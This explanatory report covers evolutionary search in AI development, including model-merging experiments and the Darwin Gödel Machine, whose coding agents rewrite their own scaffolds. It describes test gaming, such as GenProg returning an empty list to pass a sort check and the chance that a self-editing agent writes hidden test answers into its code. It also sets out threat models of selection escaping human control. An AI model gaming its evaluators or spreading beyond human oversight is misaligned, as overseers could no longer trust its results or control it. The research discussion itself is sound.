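# Evolutionary search in building AI models and software: how much is deployed and who sets the goals

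## What evolutionary search is and what it could indicate

Evolutionary search produces a design by trial and selection. A computer makes changed copies of existing candidates, scores each one, and builds the next copies from some of those it kept. The candidates can be almost anything a computer can alter and test, such as a sorting routine, the layout of a neural network, or the instructions that turn a language model into a coding assistant. The idea is about sixty years old, but it has drawn new attention in the past few years because large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and code, turned out to be good at making the changes.

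Researchers now use such loops to develop AI itself. Some loops combine trained models into new ones, some rewrite the code of software agents, and some look for better algorithms. A number of biologists and AI researchers see this as the start of a larger change, in which selection among variants shapes AI systems more than anyone's plan does. Judging whether they are right requires examining what the loops do and who controls them.

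### A small example

Suppose a warehouse wants a program that packs items into as few boxes as possible. Each box holds 10 units, and the test list has six items of sizes 4, 8, 5, 2, 6 and 5, arriving in that order. A programmer supplies three crude programs. The first gives every item its own box and uses six boxes. The second fills the newest box until the next item does not fit, then opens another, and uses five. The third puts each item in the first open box with room, opening a new one only if none has room, and uses four.

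The loop starts with a short scoring program, the evaluator, which runs all three programs on the list and ranks them. The loop drops the six-box program and passes the other two to a language model, along with a description of the task and a request for a better program. One of the edited copies sorts the items from smallest to largest before packing, and still needs four boxes. Another sorts them from largest to smallest and needs three. No program can use fewer, since the items add up to 30 units. On a real problem nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so the loop stores the new programs in its archive and picks parents again, often for hundreds of rounds.

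Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, write the same procedure in symbols. A task $C$ comes with an evaluator $E$, which takes a program $x$ and returns a score $y = E(x; C)$. At step $t$ the archive $A_t$ holds the programs evaluated so far, with their scores and some description of their features. A rule $\pi_t$, which is a probability distribution over the archive, picks a set of parents $S_t$. The language model then draws a child,

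$$x_{t+1} \sim q(\cdot \mid P_t, S_t),$$

where the prompt $P_t$ consists of the fixed task description plus notes on earlier rounds, such as which changes helped and which attempts failed. The evaluator scores the child, the child joins the archive, and the next step begins.

The search depends heavily on how $\pi_t$ chooses the parent. If the loop always picks the top scorer, it never returns to a weaker program whose idea might have led to a better one. If it draws at random from the whole archive, it wastes most of its attempts on poor programs. Drawing at random from the best few is a compromise. For most of the methods they compared, Leleu and colleagues chose the parent with a performance-based rule 85% of the time and at random otherwise.

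### Six parts that someone or something controls

Any loop of this kind has six parts, and for each of them one can ask whether a person or a machine sets it.

1. The starting material. In the example, this is the three programs that the programmer wrote. For a loop that merges models, it is the trained models that go in.
2. The search space, meaning the set of candidates that the loop is able to produce. The programmer narrows it by choosing a programming language and saying what the program must do. The language model narrows it again, since, as Leleu and colleagues point out, it reaches only the subset of programs that its training makes plausible.
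3. The source of variation. Here it is the language model. In older systems it was usually a random-number generator that changed or swapped pieces of a candidate.
4. The fitness criterion, which is what the loop scores candidates on: the number of boxes.
5. The rule for choosing parents.
6. The decision to release. Somebody reads the three-box program and installs it in the warehouse, or leaves it in the archive.

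The formal description above ends before the sixth part, because a search algorithm is finished once it has found a good candidate. In the view of the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, the reproduction that counts happens at release. They accept that developers may run evolutionary procedures inside a contained environment, and they see humans as exercising control by choosing which systems to develop, approve and put on the market.

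The fourth part is harder to set than it looks, because the evaluator may measure something other than what its author intended. An evaluator that only counts boxes would give a perfect score to a program that throws all the items away. A similar failure occurred with GenProg, an early system that used evolutionary search to fix bugs and worked from tests that people had written. As adaptivesoftware recounts in *The artificial life lesson*, the tests for one sorting program checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that returned an empty list. People had set that fitness criterion and still did not get what they wanted, so who set a criterion and whether it worked as intended are separate questions.

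### Natural and artificial selection

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), their differences lead to different rates of survival and reproduction (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect those rates, so that fitness is inherited (heredity). Theorists still argue over details, such as how to treat changes due to chance, but *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes the three conditions as a generally accepted summary.

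The packing loop meets all three conditions. Its programs pack in different ways, better packers get more children, and a child keeps most of its parent's code. If the loop drew parents at random from the whole archive at every step, children would still inherit code, but better packers would no longer get more children, so the loop would fail the second condition.

Lewontin's conditions do not require DNA. They also don't specify what varies or what selects, as Boudry and Friederich stress, so selection by a dog breeder, a drought or a scoring script can satisfy them. Charles Darwin did distinguish between human and natural selection, and chose the latter term "to mark its relation to man's power of selection". In artificial selection a person decides which animals breed, while in natural selection nobody decides, and individuals with some advantage tend to survive longer and leave more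 young. "Man selects only for his own good", Darwin wrote in the chapter *Natural Selection* of *On the Origin of Species*, whereas nature selects for the good of the creature.

Darwin also described a middle case, which he called unconscious selection. Greyhound owners each try to keep the best dogs, and this changes the breed even though they don't intend it to. Similarly, thousands of people pick the AI model that suits them without meaning to steer how models develop. For Boudry and Friederich, an animal population is domesticated if people decide which animals breed, and it goes feral once the animals decide for themselves. They add that this is a matter of degree, and that house cats, most of which choose their own mates, are at best half domesticated.

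Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* dates genetic algorithms, which evolve candidate solutions inside a computer, to the 1960s. John Holland's 1975 book set out the theory, and John Koza's *Genetic Programming* extended the method to whole programs in 1992, according to Gonzales's *AI Isn’t Just Writing Code, It’s Evolving It*. Evolutionary architecture search applied the method to the layout of neural networks. It alters the list of layers and connections, trains each variant for a while, and keeps the layouts that perform best. Google researchers ran this at large scale from about 2017. In the same year DeepMind introduced population-based training, which trains many copies of a network in parallel, periodically overwrites weak copies with the weights of strong ones, and then slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The main change since then is the use of language models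 to write the edits. Random edits break most programs, while a language model can write edits that run. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes FunSearch, from 2024, as the foundational system of this type and cites a survey that already lists more than 180 papers on the approach.

### The claim, and two quantities that would test it

Some researchers claim that the growing use of these loops is an early sign of selection overtaking human design in AI. The best-known recent source for this claim is *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment with no one in charge. Its example of an ecosystem inside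 a computer is Tierra, where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. No one scores the programs, and parasites appear. *Evolvable AI* argues that certain techniques at the front of AI development are "edging closer" to ecosystem scenarios, and that the most innovative of them involves coding agents that rewrite their own code. Boudry disagrees because people still write the tests.

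*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) argues that once AI systems help to design their successors, the traits of later systems will depend partly on human engineering and partly on how successful earlier systems were at producing descendants. It acknowledges that, at least at first, people will decide which systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow.

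Hendrycks (2023) makes the strongest claim. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he expects that after the early stages natural selection will mostly determine what AI systems are like, and that it will favour selfish ones. This selection would come from competition, as companies and armies adopt the agents that win, rivals copy them, and cautious designs lose ground. This could happen even if no laboratory ever ran an evolutionary algorithm, so finding that few deployed systems come from evolutionary search would not refute his argument. It would only remove one piece of evidence that people might cite for it.

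"Selection overtaking design" also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, people write a test for the artifact instead of writing the artifact itself. Nobody wrote the three-box program, for instance. Every evolutionary loop works this way by definition, so the open question is how much of the software and how many of the models in real use were made like this. On the strong reading, people also stop deciding what the test rewards and which results go into use. The weak reading could be largely true while the strong one is not true at all. Nearly all supermarket food comes from artificially selected plants and animals, for example, but people don't see this as a sign that they are losing control of agriculture.

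The first quantity to look for is the share of deployed artifacts (models, agents and pieces of code in real use) that come from such loops. Counting artifacts and counting use can give opposite impressions, since one scheduling rule in a large data centre may get more use than a thousand published models that nobody runs. Either count requires knowing where each artifact came from. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes to regulators that developers of high-impact agent systems keep lineage records for this purpose, covering prompts, memory, tool libraries, merged models and more. Without such records, any estimate of the share has to rest on what developers choose to disclose.

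The second quantity is how many of the six parts people still set. This count is a crude measure because some parts matter more than others. Boudry and Friederich distinguish the direction of variation from the guidance of selection and consider the second far more consequential. On that view, a team gives up little control if a language model makes every edit but people write the evaluator and approve each release. It gives up more if a model writes the evaluator, although the count falls by one in both cases.

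Rana and Singh offer a different checklist, for judging whether a deployed agent system contains a working evolutionary loop. They look for five things: the ability to create new instances, prompts or code that persist from one instance to the next, a source of variation, selection pressure (which may come from benchmarks, user engagement or the market), and access to the outside world through channels such as browsers and cloud accounts. The packing loop has persistence, variation and selection, but it cannot launch copies of itself or access anything beyond its test list. Most people would probably name those two gaps if asked why it seems harmless.

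Human control of every part of the search does not guarantee a good outcome. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) proposes measuring reproductive success and human interests separately, to reveal when selection favours lineages that leave people worse off. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding under human control can also go wrong.

### A narrow count and a broad count

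The share depends heavily on what one accepts as a loop, so it makes sense to keep two counts.

The narrow count includes a procedure only if scores influence which candidates become parents and each child inherits something from its parents, such as code, weights or settings. Such a procedure satisfies Lewontin's conditions, and small improvements can accumulate over many rounds. The broad count includes any automated procedure that generates candidates, scores them and keeps some, whether or not the next batch builds on the ones it kept.

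Best-of-many sampling belongs only in the broad count. For example, a script might ask a language model for a hundred packing programs, each written from scratch, and keep the one that uses the fewest boxes. This process has variation and selection, but no program descends from another. If the script then pastes the winner into the next prompt and asks for an improvement, the procedure belongs in the narrow count.

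Hyperparameter sweeps also belong in the broad count. Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate, and a sweep tries many combinations and keeps the best. Some sweeps use earlier results to decide which combinations to try next. These are closer to the border, but they fit better in the broad count as long as no new combination is a modified copy of a particular earlier one. Population-based training falls on the other side of the border because it explicitly copies earlier combinations and modifies them.

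Ordinary gradient training, the method behind practically every modern neural network, belongs in neither count because it works on a single network, with no rival variants to score and discard. For each weight, the computer calculates which direction of change would reduce the error. It then moves all the weights a little in those directions and repeats the process. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) does offer an evolutionary interpretation, in which the random initial weights supply the variation and gradient descent acts as the selective force. But the paper notes that nothing regenerates the variation afterwards, so there is only one round of selection, however strong. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, since the model produces many attempts and a reward signal scores them. This report groups it with gradient training because its usual form keeps none of the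 attempts as a parent and uses the scores to adjust one set of weights. This is a judgement call, and someone who wanted the broad count to be as broad as possible could include it.

These choices greatly affect the answer. Developers tune most serious models with some kind of automated sweep, so the broad share is bound to be high, and we could learn little from it about whether selection is displacing design. Including gradient training would bring it close to 100%. The narrow share is more informative, but both shares leave out evolutionary cycles that people run by hand. When a company takes last year's model, reuses its architecture and data, tries several changes and ships the best result, variation, heredity and selection are all present. Hendrycks counts such reuse as heredity (he calls it retention) even if the new model trains from scratch. As Boudry and Friederich put it, though,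 GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild with slightly altered copies of itself.

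## Experiments on merging models by evolutionary search

Model merging makes a new model by doing arithmetic on the weights of trained ones, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It needs no further training and, as Sakana AI (2024) points out, no graphics processor. Because making variants takes so little computation, nearly all the computation in an evolutionary loop goes into scoring them. Most of the experiments below come from staff at Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that builds its research around evolutionary methods.

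### Why related models can be combined

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a useless network. The units inside a layer have no fixed order, and shuffling them along with their connections does not change what the network computes. Two networks may therefore hold nearly the same feature in different positions, so averaging blends unrelated numbers. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) describes a way to reorder one network's units to line up with the other's. After this alignment, blends of two wide ResNets, a common type of image classifier, showed no rise in error.

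Models with a common ancestor mostly avoid the problem. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on narrower data, so models fine-tuned from the same ancestor start with the same weights, and the training tends to change them only slightly. Researchers often picture a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the error. Training moves a model downhill into a basin. If two fine-tuned models are in the same basin, the ground between them is also low, so a blend of the two has low error.

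In tests on language tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that even fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model can end up in a small set of separate basins. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) makes the same point.

Most merging methods work with the changes that fine-tuning made. If the ancestor has weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and the fine-tuned model $k$ has weights $\theta_k$, the difference $\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}}$ is called a task vector. The merged model is

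$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \tau_k,$$

where $\lambda_k$ says how strongly parent $k$ contributes. The changes can interfere with each other, and two widely used methods try to reduce this. TIES sets the small changes to zero, lets the models vote on the direction of each remaining change, and averages only the changes that agree with the vote. DARE deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

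Each merging method has settings, which together form the merge recipe. Hobbyists used to find good recipes by trial and error. Sakana AI's researchers also tried this with Japanese language models and mathematics models, but found no recipe that worked.

### Searching for a recipe

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) then automated the search in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in January 2025. They wanted to make a model that solves mathematical word problems in Japanese. They chose three parent models by hand: Shisa Gamma, which is good at Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel, which are good at mathematics. All three descend from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

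Their first search space, which they call the parameter space, covers the mixing of weights. The recipe combined TIES with DARE. For each parent, the search set the share of its changes to keep and how strongly to add them, which made six numbers in total. The method allows separate numbers for every layer, but more complicated recipes brought no notable gain, which the team put down to limited scoring data.

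The search algorithm was CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws a batch of recipes at random around a central one, builds and scores a model from each, moves the centre towards the recipes that scored best, and draws again. It also adjusts the shape of the distribution it draws from, so that it tries more recipes in directions that have scored well. Akiba and colleagues started every number at 0.5 and ran 1,000 trials. Their formula for the batch size gives nine recipes per round for six numbers, or about 110 rounds.

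A simplified round of the search starts with a Japanese parent and a mathematics parent, each with its layers split into an early and a late group. A recipe has two coefficients, which set the Japanese parent's share in each group. If an early weight is 0.30 in the Japanese parent and 0.10 in the mathematics parent, a coefficient of 0.8 gives $0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.26$. The algorithm draws four recipes around a centre of 0.5 for both coefficients, and the evaluator tests each merged model on 20 problems. The scores in this example are invented.

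| Candidate | Japanese share, early layers | Japanese share, late layers | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 |

Selection keeps candidates 1 and 2, and their average, 0.7 and 0.35, becomes the new centre. This example uses a plain average, whereas CMA-ES gives the best candidate more weight. Both candidates have more of the Japanese model in the early layers and less in the late ones, so the algorithm stretches its sampling distribution in that direction before drawing four more.

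The loop can now delete all four merged models, because only the recipes evolve and the next four models will be built from the same two parents. The procedure belongs in the narrow count because new recipes take their settings from high-scoring earlier ones, but it is a borderline case because each new recipe is based on an average of those earlier recipes rather than on a particular one.

The other search space, called data flow space, is the order of layers. Each parent is a stack of 32 layers that text passes through in turn. The search lists the layers of model A, then those of model B, and puts three copies of this list in a row. This gives 192 slots, each with a switch that includes or skips the layer, and $2^{192}$ possible stacks. The weights inside the layers do not change. A layer may now receive input from one it never followed in training, so the search also tunes a scaling factor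 for such junctions. Without these factors, the evolved model's performance fell by more than 20 percent. CMA-ES ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates. A model from the weight search can also be a parent in the layer search.

### What the merged models scored

The final test used the Japanese part of MGSM, which consists of translations of the first 250 test problems in GSM8K, a set of English school mathematics problems. For the search, Akiba and colleagues translated the other 1,069 GSM8K test problems, so the two sets did not overlap. They avoided GSM8K's training problems because open mathematics models had already trained on them, which made scores on them unreliable. For the layer search, they set aside 200 of the 1,069 problems to choose the final version. An answer counted as correct only if the last number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

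| Model | Weights (billions) | Japanese mathematics, % of 250 | Japanese language, average of 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (parent) | 7 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 7 | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (parent) | 7 | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merged, weights mixed | 7 | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Merged, layers rearranged | 10 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Merged, both | 10 | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| Llama 2 | 70 | 18.0 | 64.5 |
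| Japanese StableLM | 70 | 17.2 | 68.3 |
| Swallow | 70 | 13.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | 50.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | not public | 78.8 | not tested |

With 250 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. The 22-point lead over the best parent is much larger than that error, but the two best merged models and GPT-3.5 scored too close together to rank. The layer results may also be slightly inflated, because the team tried every ordering of the parents and reported the best.

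The parents' low scores partly reflect the language rule. WizardMath solves 83.2% of GSM8K in English, so it scored low on this test largely because of the Japanese, and the merged model recovered only part of a skill that one parent already had. On problems that a layer-merged model got right and its mathematics parent got wrong, the team often found that the parent had reasoned correctly but in English.

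The gain in general Japanese calls for similar caution, because one of the nine tasks is MGSM itself. The merged model scored 50.0 on that task and its Japanese parent scored 29.6, a difference that accounts for about half of the rise in the average. Most of the rest came from two question-answering tasks, while the score on a test of logical inference fell.

Akiba and colleagues also compared the search with methods that take less compute. Merging the same parents with default settings from a popular tutorial scored 4.4% with TIES and 35.2% with DARE and TIES together. Fine-tuning a parent on the same 1,069 problems reached 43.2% at best, and that model's Japanese average was only 55.9. The search clearly beat the defaults, but the researchers did not try a thousand random recipes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from inheritance between rounds and how much from testing many recipes.

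They did the same with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The parents were Shisa Gamma and the language part of LLaVA 1.6. Answers were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, and those not in Japanese got zero. On 500 general questions, mixing weights raised the score from LLaVA's 14.3 to 19.7. The search used other questions from the same source. On 50 questions about 42 images, mostly of Japanese subjects, the score rose from 41.1 to 51.2, against 40.5 for a Japanese model of the same size. TIES with default settings already reached 16.0 and 46.5, so roughly half of the improvement on the second test needed no search. Fifty questions is also a small sample, and the comparison included no larger vision-language model.

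### Letting merged models become parents

In the experiments described so far, the parent models stayed fixed and the search evolved recipes for combining them. In two later Sakana AI projects, merged models could become parents of new models.

Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, began with three copies of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned for one skill: writing code, operating a computer system, or querying a database. CycleQD keeps one archive per skill. In the coding archive, models sit in a grid according to their scores on the other two skills, and each cell keeps only the best coder. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore survive if nothing better occupies its cell. At each step, CycleQD moves to the next archive, picks two parents, favoring strong ones, and merges their task vectors in random proportions. It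 then mutates the child by rescaling the main components of its weight changes, scores it on all three skills, and considers it for all three archives. After 1,200 generations, it merges the best models from the three archives into one.

That final model averaged 52.4% across the three skills on held-out test problems. The strongest single expert averaged 45.6%, a plain average of the three experts 46.7%, and a model fine-tuned on all the data together 47.0%. GPT-3.5 averaged 53.7%. An ordinary evolutionary search over mixing proportions came closest, at 51.6%, so the archives added less than one percentage point. The type of mutation mattered more. The average was 49.4% with no mutation, 48.5% with random noise, and 51.7% with rescaling of the main components.

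*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduces M2N2, short for Model Merging of Natural Niches. One of its three new features is that the groups of weights sharing a coefficient can change during the search, whereas earlier methods fix them. M2N2 cuts the list of weights at a random point and mixes the two parents at one ratio before the cut and the complementary ratio after it. The merged model can then become a parent and be cut again, so the number of boundaries between groups grows over time.

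The models also compete for data. If $s(x_j \mid \theta_i)$ is model $i$'s score on problem $j$, its fitness is

$$f(\theta_i) = \sum_j \frac{s(x_j \mid \theta_i)}{z_j + \epsilon}\, c_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the sum of all the archive's scores on that problem, $c_j$ is the total reward available for it, and $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. With $c_j = 1$, a problem that ten models solve gives each of them about a tenth of a point, and a problem that only one solves gives that model nearly a full point. Rare abilities therefore stay in the archive. The last feature is the matching of parents. M2N2 picks the first by fitness, and favours as the second a model that does well where the first does badly, with extra credit for problems that few others solve.

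Abrantes and colleagues merged WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model that is good at shopping tasks on a simulated website. Both descend from Llama 2 7B. WizardMath scored 74.2% on the GSM8K math test and 0 on shopping, while AgentEvol scored 6.3% on GSM8K and 88.9 on shopping. The merged model scored 40.2% on GSM8K, a little over half of WizardMath's score, and 86.8 on shopping. Its average of 63.5 is far above either parent's. A standard genetic algorithm with the same budget of 1,000 evaluations averaged 60.1, and CMA-ES with one coefficient per layer averaged 49.1. Removing the movable cuts lowered the average by 2.3 points. Removing the matching of parents lowered it by 0.45, which is smaller than the variation between the three runs, so there is little evidence yet that matching helps with language models.

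The search scored recipes on GSM8K's training problems, which was a weakness because mathematics models had trained on them. Akiba and colleagues had rejected the same set for that reason. The reported scores are still fair because they come from GSM8K's test problems, but the search may have favoured recipes that preserved memorised answers.

GENOME, from *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025), applies crossover, mutation and selection to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) compared it with Model Swarms, a search method that adjusts each model's weights, guided by the best and worst versions found so far. With two adapters to merge, the methods scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Over five runs each, GENOME scored 0.547 to 0.559 and Model Swarms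 scored 0.546 to 0.553.

### Six generations of merging

The main question about such populations is whether they keep improving. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, followed three lineages of a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, for six generations. In each generation, Gilestro trained each lineage's adapter on one new skill, such as answering science questions, and on a few examples of earlier skills. Gilestro then merged lineages with one another in only some of the populations.

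When merging was compulsory, accuracy over the six skills kept pace with the unmerged lineages for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. When lineages could reject a merge that did not beat the unmerged parent, they rejected 44% of proposed merges in the first generation and all of them by the sixth. They finished at 0.792, against 0.796 for lineages that never merged and 0.80 for a single model taught the six skills in sequence. Adding selection, by restarting the weakest lineage from the strongest after each generation, did not give merging an advantage either.

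Gilestro attributes the collapse partly to dilution. If one of three parents has learned something and the other two have not, averaging shrinks that change to a third. This does little harm on easy tasks, where merges of three specialists beat every parent, by 0.65 to 0.59 with a half-billion-weight model. On hard tasks with a 7-billion-weight model, the average only matched the best specialist at 0.41, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. The strengths in the recipe that Akiba and colleagues evolved summed to nearly 2, not 1, which may have offset some of this dilution. Conflicting habits add to the damage. If one parent has learned to answer "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2", the child must get one of them wrong. However, moving such a conflict earlier or later in the schedule did not change when the collapse happened, so something else that grows with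 each generation must be involved.

These results come from one small base model and three training runs per condition, and every lineage could learn each new skill by training. Merging is more useful when the parents' training data are secret or retraining is too expensive, which was the situation Akiba and colleagues faced. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that models will improve indefinitely if they are repeatedly merged with one another.

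### Tools for ordinary users

Most hobbyists merge with mergekit, an open-source toolkit that supports the common methods, such as TIES, DARE and stacking layers from different models. Since 2024, both mergekit and Optuna Hub, a collection of add-ons for a general optimisation library, have offered evolutionary merging. The user picks the parent models, the merging method and a scoring task, and the software searches for settings that score well, which the user can apply without understanding why they work.

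Scoring takes the most compute, because every candidate has to answer every question. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimated that the 1,000-trial search by Akiba and colleagues would take over a month on one Nvidia 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. They thought this was probably why evolved merges were absent from public leaderboards, where other merged models were common.

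Their own method cuts the computation needed for scoring about fiftyfold by asking only 2% of the questions. It uses item response theory, a technique from school testing that estimates a student's ability and each question's difficulty from patterns of right and wrong answers. Each parent first takes the full test. The method then assumes that a merged model's abilities are a blend of its parents', estimates the proportions from the few questions it asks, and predicts the remaining answers. On Japanese GSM8K the result was competitive with a search on the full data. *Mergenetic* (2025) packages these estimators in a library built on mergekit. Another approach, Bayesian optimisation, uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next recipe. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), it gives competitive merges with far fewer evaluations, particularly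 when only the mixing proportions need to be set.

### What limits the method

Weight mixing needs parents with the same architecture and, in practice, a common ancestor that neither has changed much from. Kuroki and colleagues merged pairs of image-segmentation models and found that the similarity of the parents correlated with the success of the merge at 0.83, although with only six pairs. The best merge kept 97% of its parents' performance on average and the worst kept 62%. Rearranging layers does not require a common ancestor in principle, but Akiba and colleagues report that their scaling factors stop working if one parent was fine-tuned for much longer than the other.

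The quality of the parents also roughly limits how good the merged model can be. When Akiba and colleagues repeated their search with 13-billion-weight parents, the best merged model scored 34.0% on Japanese mathematics. This was far above its parents' 13.2% and 8.0%, but well below the 55.2% reached by merging smaller models, which were better at mathematics. Adding eight irrelevant parents, such as a biomedical model and several for other languages, lowered the score from 50.0% to 40.8%. Licence restrictions also carry over to merged models. WizardMath's licence forbids commercial use, so the team ran another search with openly licensed parents, and the resulting model scored 52.4%.

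The third limit is overfitting, which depends on how many recipes the loop tries and how many questions it uses to score them. With 1,069 problems, the error on any one score is about 1.5 points, and six numbers leave little room to memorise answers. With 20 problems, about 2% of that set, the error is around 11 points, and the top-scoring recipe out of a thousand could easily be there by luck. MERGE³ includes a statistical correction largely for this reason.

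Automerger, an experiment by Maxime Labonne, who writes guides to merging, carried a more open-ended version of the risk. It repeatedly merged two random models from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by fixed benchmarks. Merged models that scored well could enter the ranking and be merged again. Akiba and colleagues predicted that such a process would produce models overfitted to the leaderboard's benchmarks. Labonne said he was less interested in better models than in data on how merging works.

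## Experiments on coding agents that rewrite their own code

Unlike model merging, which changes a model's weights, another group of experiments keeps the language model fixed and evolves its scaffold, the code that turns the model into an agent. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold gives it instructions, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and determines when the work is finished. The same model can do much better in one scaffold than in another. In February 2026 the research institute Epoch AI changed the scaffold, token limits and test environments it uses to test models on software repairs. The models it retested then scored significantly higher, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

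A scaffold is an ordinary program, so a coding agent can edit scaffolds, including its own. An agent that has become better at programming may also make better edits to itself, whereas a merged model is no better at merging than its parents were.

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such a proof for a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each rewrite on programming tasks instead.

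### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The team used two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. The team drew its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked. Polyglot contains exercises in several languages, including C++, Rust and Python, most of which ask for a solution written from scratch in one file.

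The search starts from an archive containing a single agent, which the team deliberately kept simple. This agent has one prompt and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views, creates or overwrites files. To change one line with the second tool, the agent has to rewrite the whole file. Each round has five steps.

1. **Choosing a parent.** The loop draws an agent from the archive at random, with odds that depend on its score and on how many children it already has.
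2. **Diagnosis.** Another model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. The prompt asks o1 for one improvement that would help on any project, phrased as a request to a software engineer.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent carries out this request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. **Staged testing.** On SWE-bench, the child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
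5. **Admission.** A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The loop discards the others.

The team ran 80 rounds, each producing one child agent. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, so the archive ended up with about 41 of them.

The record given to o1 for diagnosis includes the official tests, which the agent is not shown while it works on a task, so a child agent could in principle end up with answers written into its code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

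### Why weaker agents get chosen

Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of tasks that agent $i$ solves, and $n_i$ the number of its children that can still edit code. The probability of choosing agent $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i - \alpha_0)}}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

with $\lambda = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$. The factor $s_i$ rises with the score, most steeply around 50%. The factor $h_i$ starts at 1 and drops to a half after one child and a third after two. Only agents with a perfect score are excluded.

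An example archive has two agents. The stronger one solves 50% of its tasks and has nine children, and the weaker one solves 30% and has none. For the stronger agent, $s = 1/(1 + e^0) = 0.5$ and $h = 1/10$, so its weight is 0.05. For the weaker one, $s = 1/(1 + e^2) \approx 0.119$ and $h = 1$, so its weight is 0.119. The loop would therefore pick the weaker agent about 70% of the time. Before the stronger agent had any children, the loop would have picked it 81% of the time. Its weight falls below the weaker agent's once it has four children.

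After nine attempts to improve a strong agent, a tenth may be less useful than a first attempt to improve an agent with a different design. Weaker agents can also have strong descendants. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best final agent, from around rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents.

### What the search achieved

The team also ran three reduced versions of the system. In one, the first agent made every edit, so later agents never used their improved skills on themselves. Another had no archive and always edited the most recent working agent. The third always edited the best agent so far. All scores in the table come from the task subsets that the search itself used.

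| Version | SWE-bench Verified, % | Polyglot, % |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, edits the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

Without an archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit hampered every later one. When the first agent made every edit, the search still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. So roughly three fifths of the improvement came from an unchanging editor working with an archive, and letting the agents improve their own editing accounts for at most the rest. The 11-point gap on SWE-bench is about three times the 3.5-point standard error of a single score on 200 tasks. That is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence that self-improvement helped, since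 these appear to be single runs. On Polyglot the team repeated the full search three times and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

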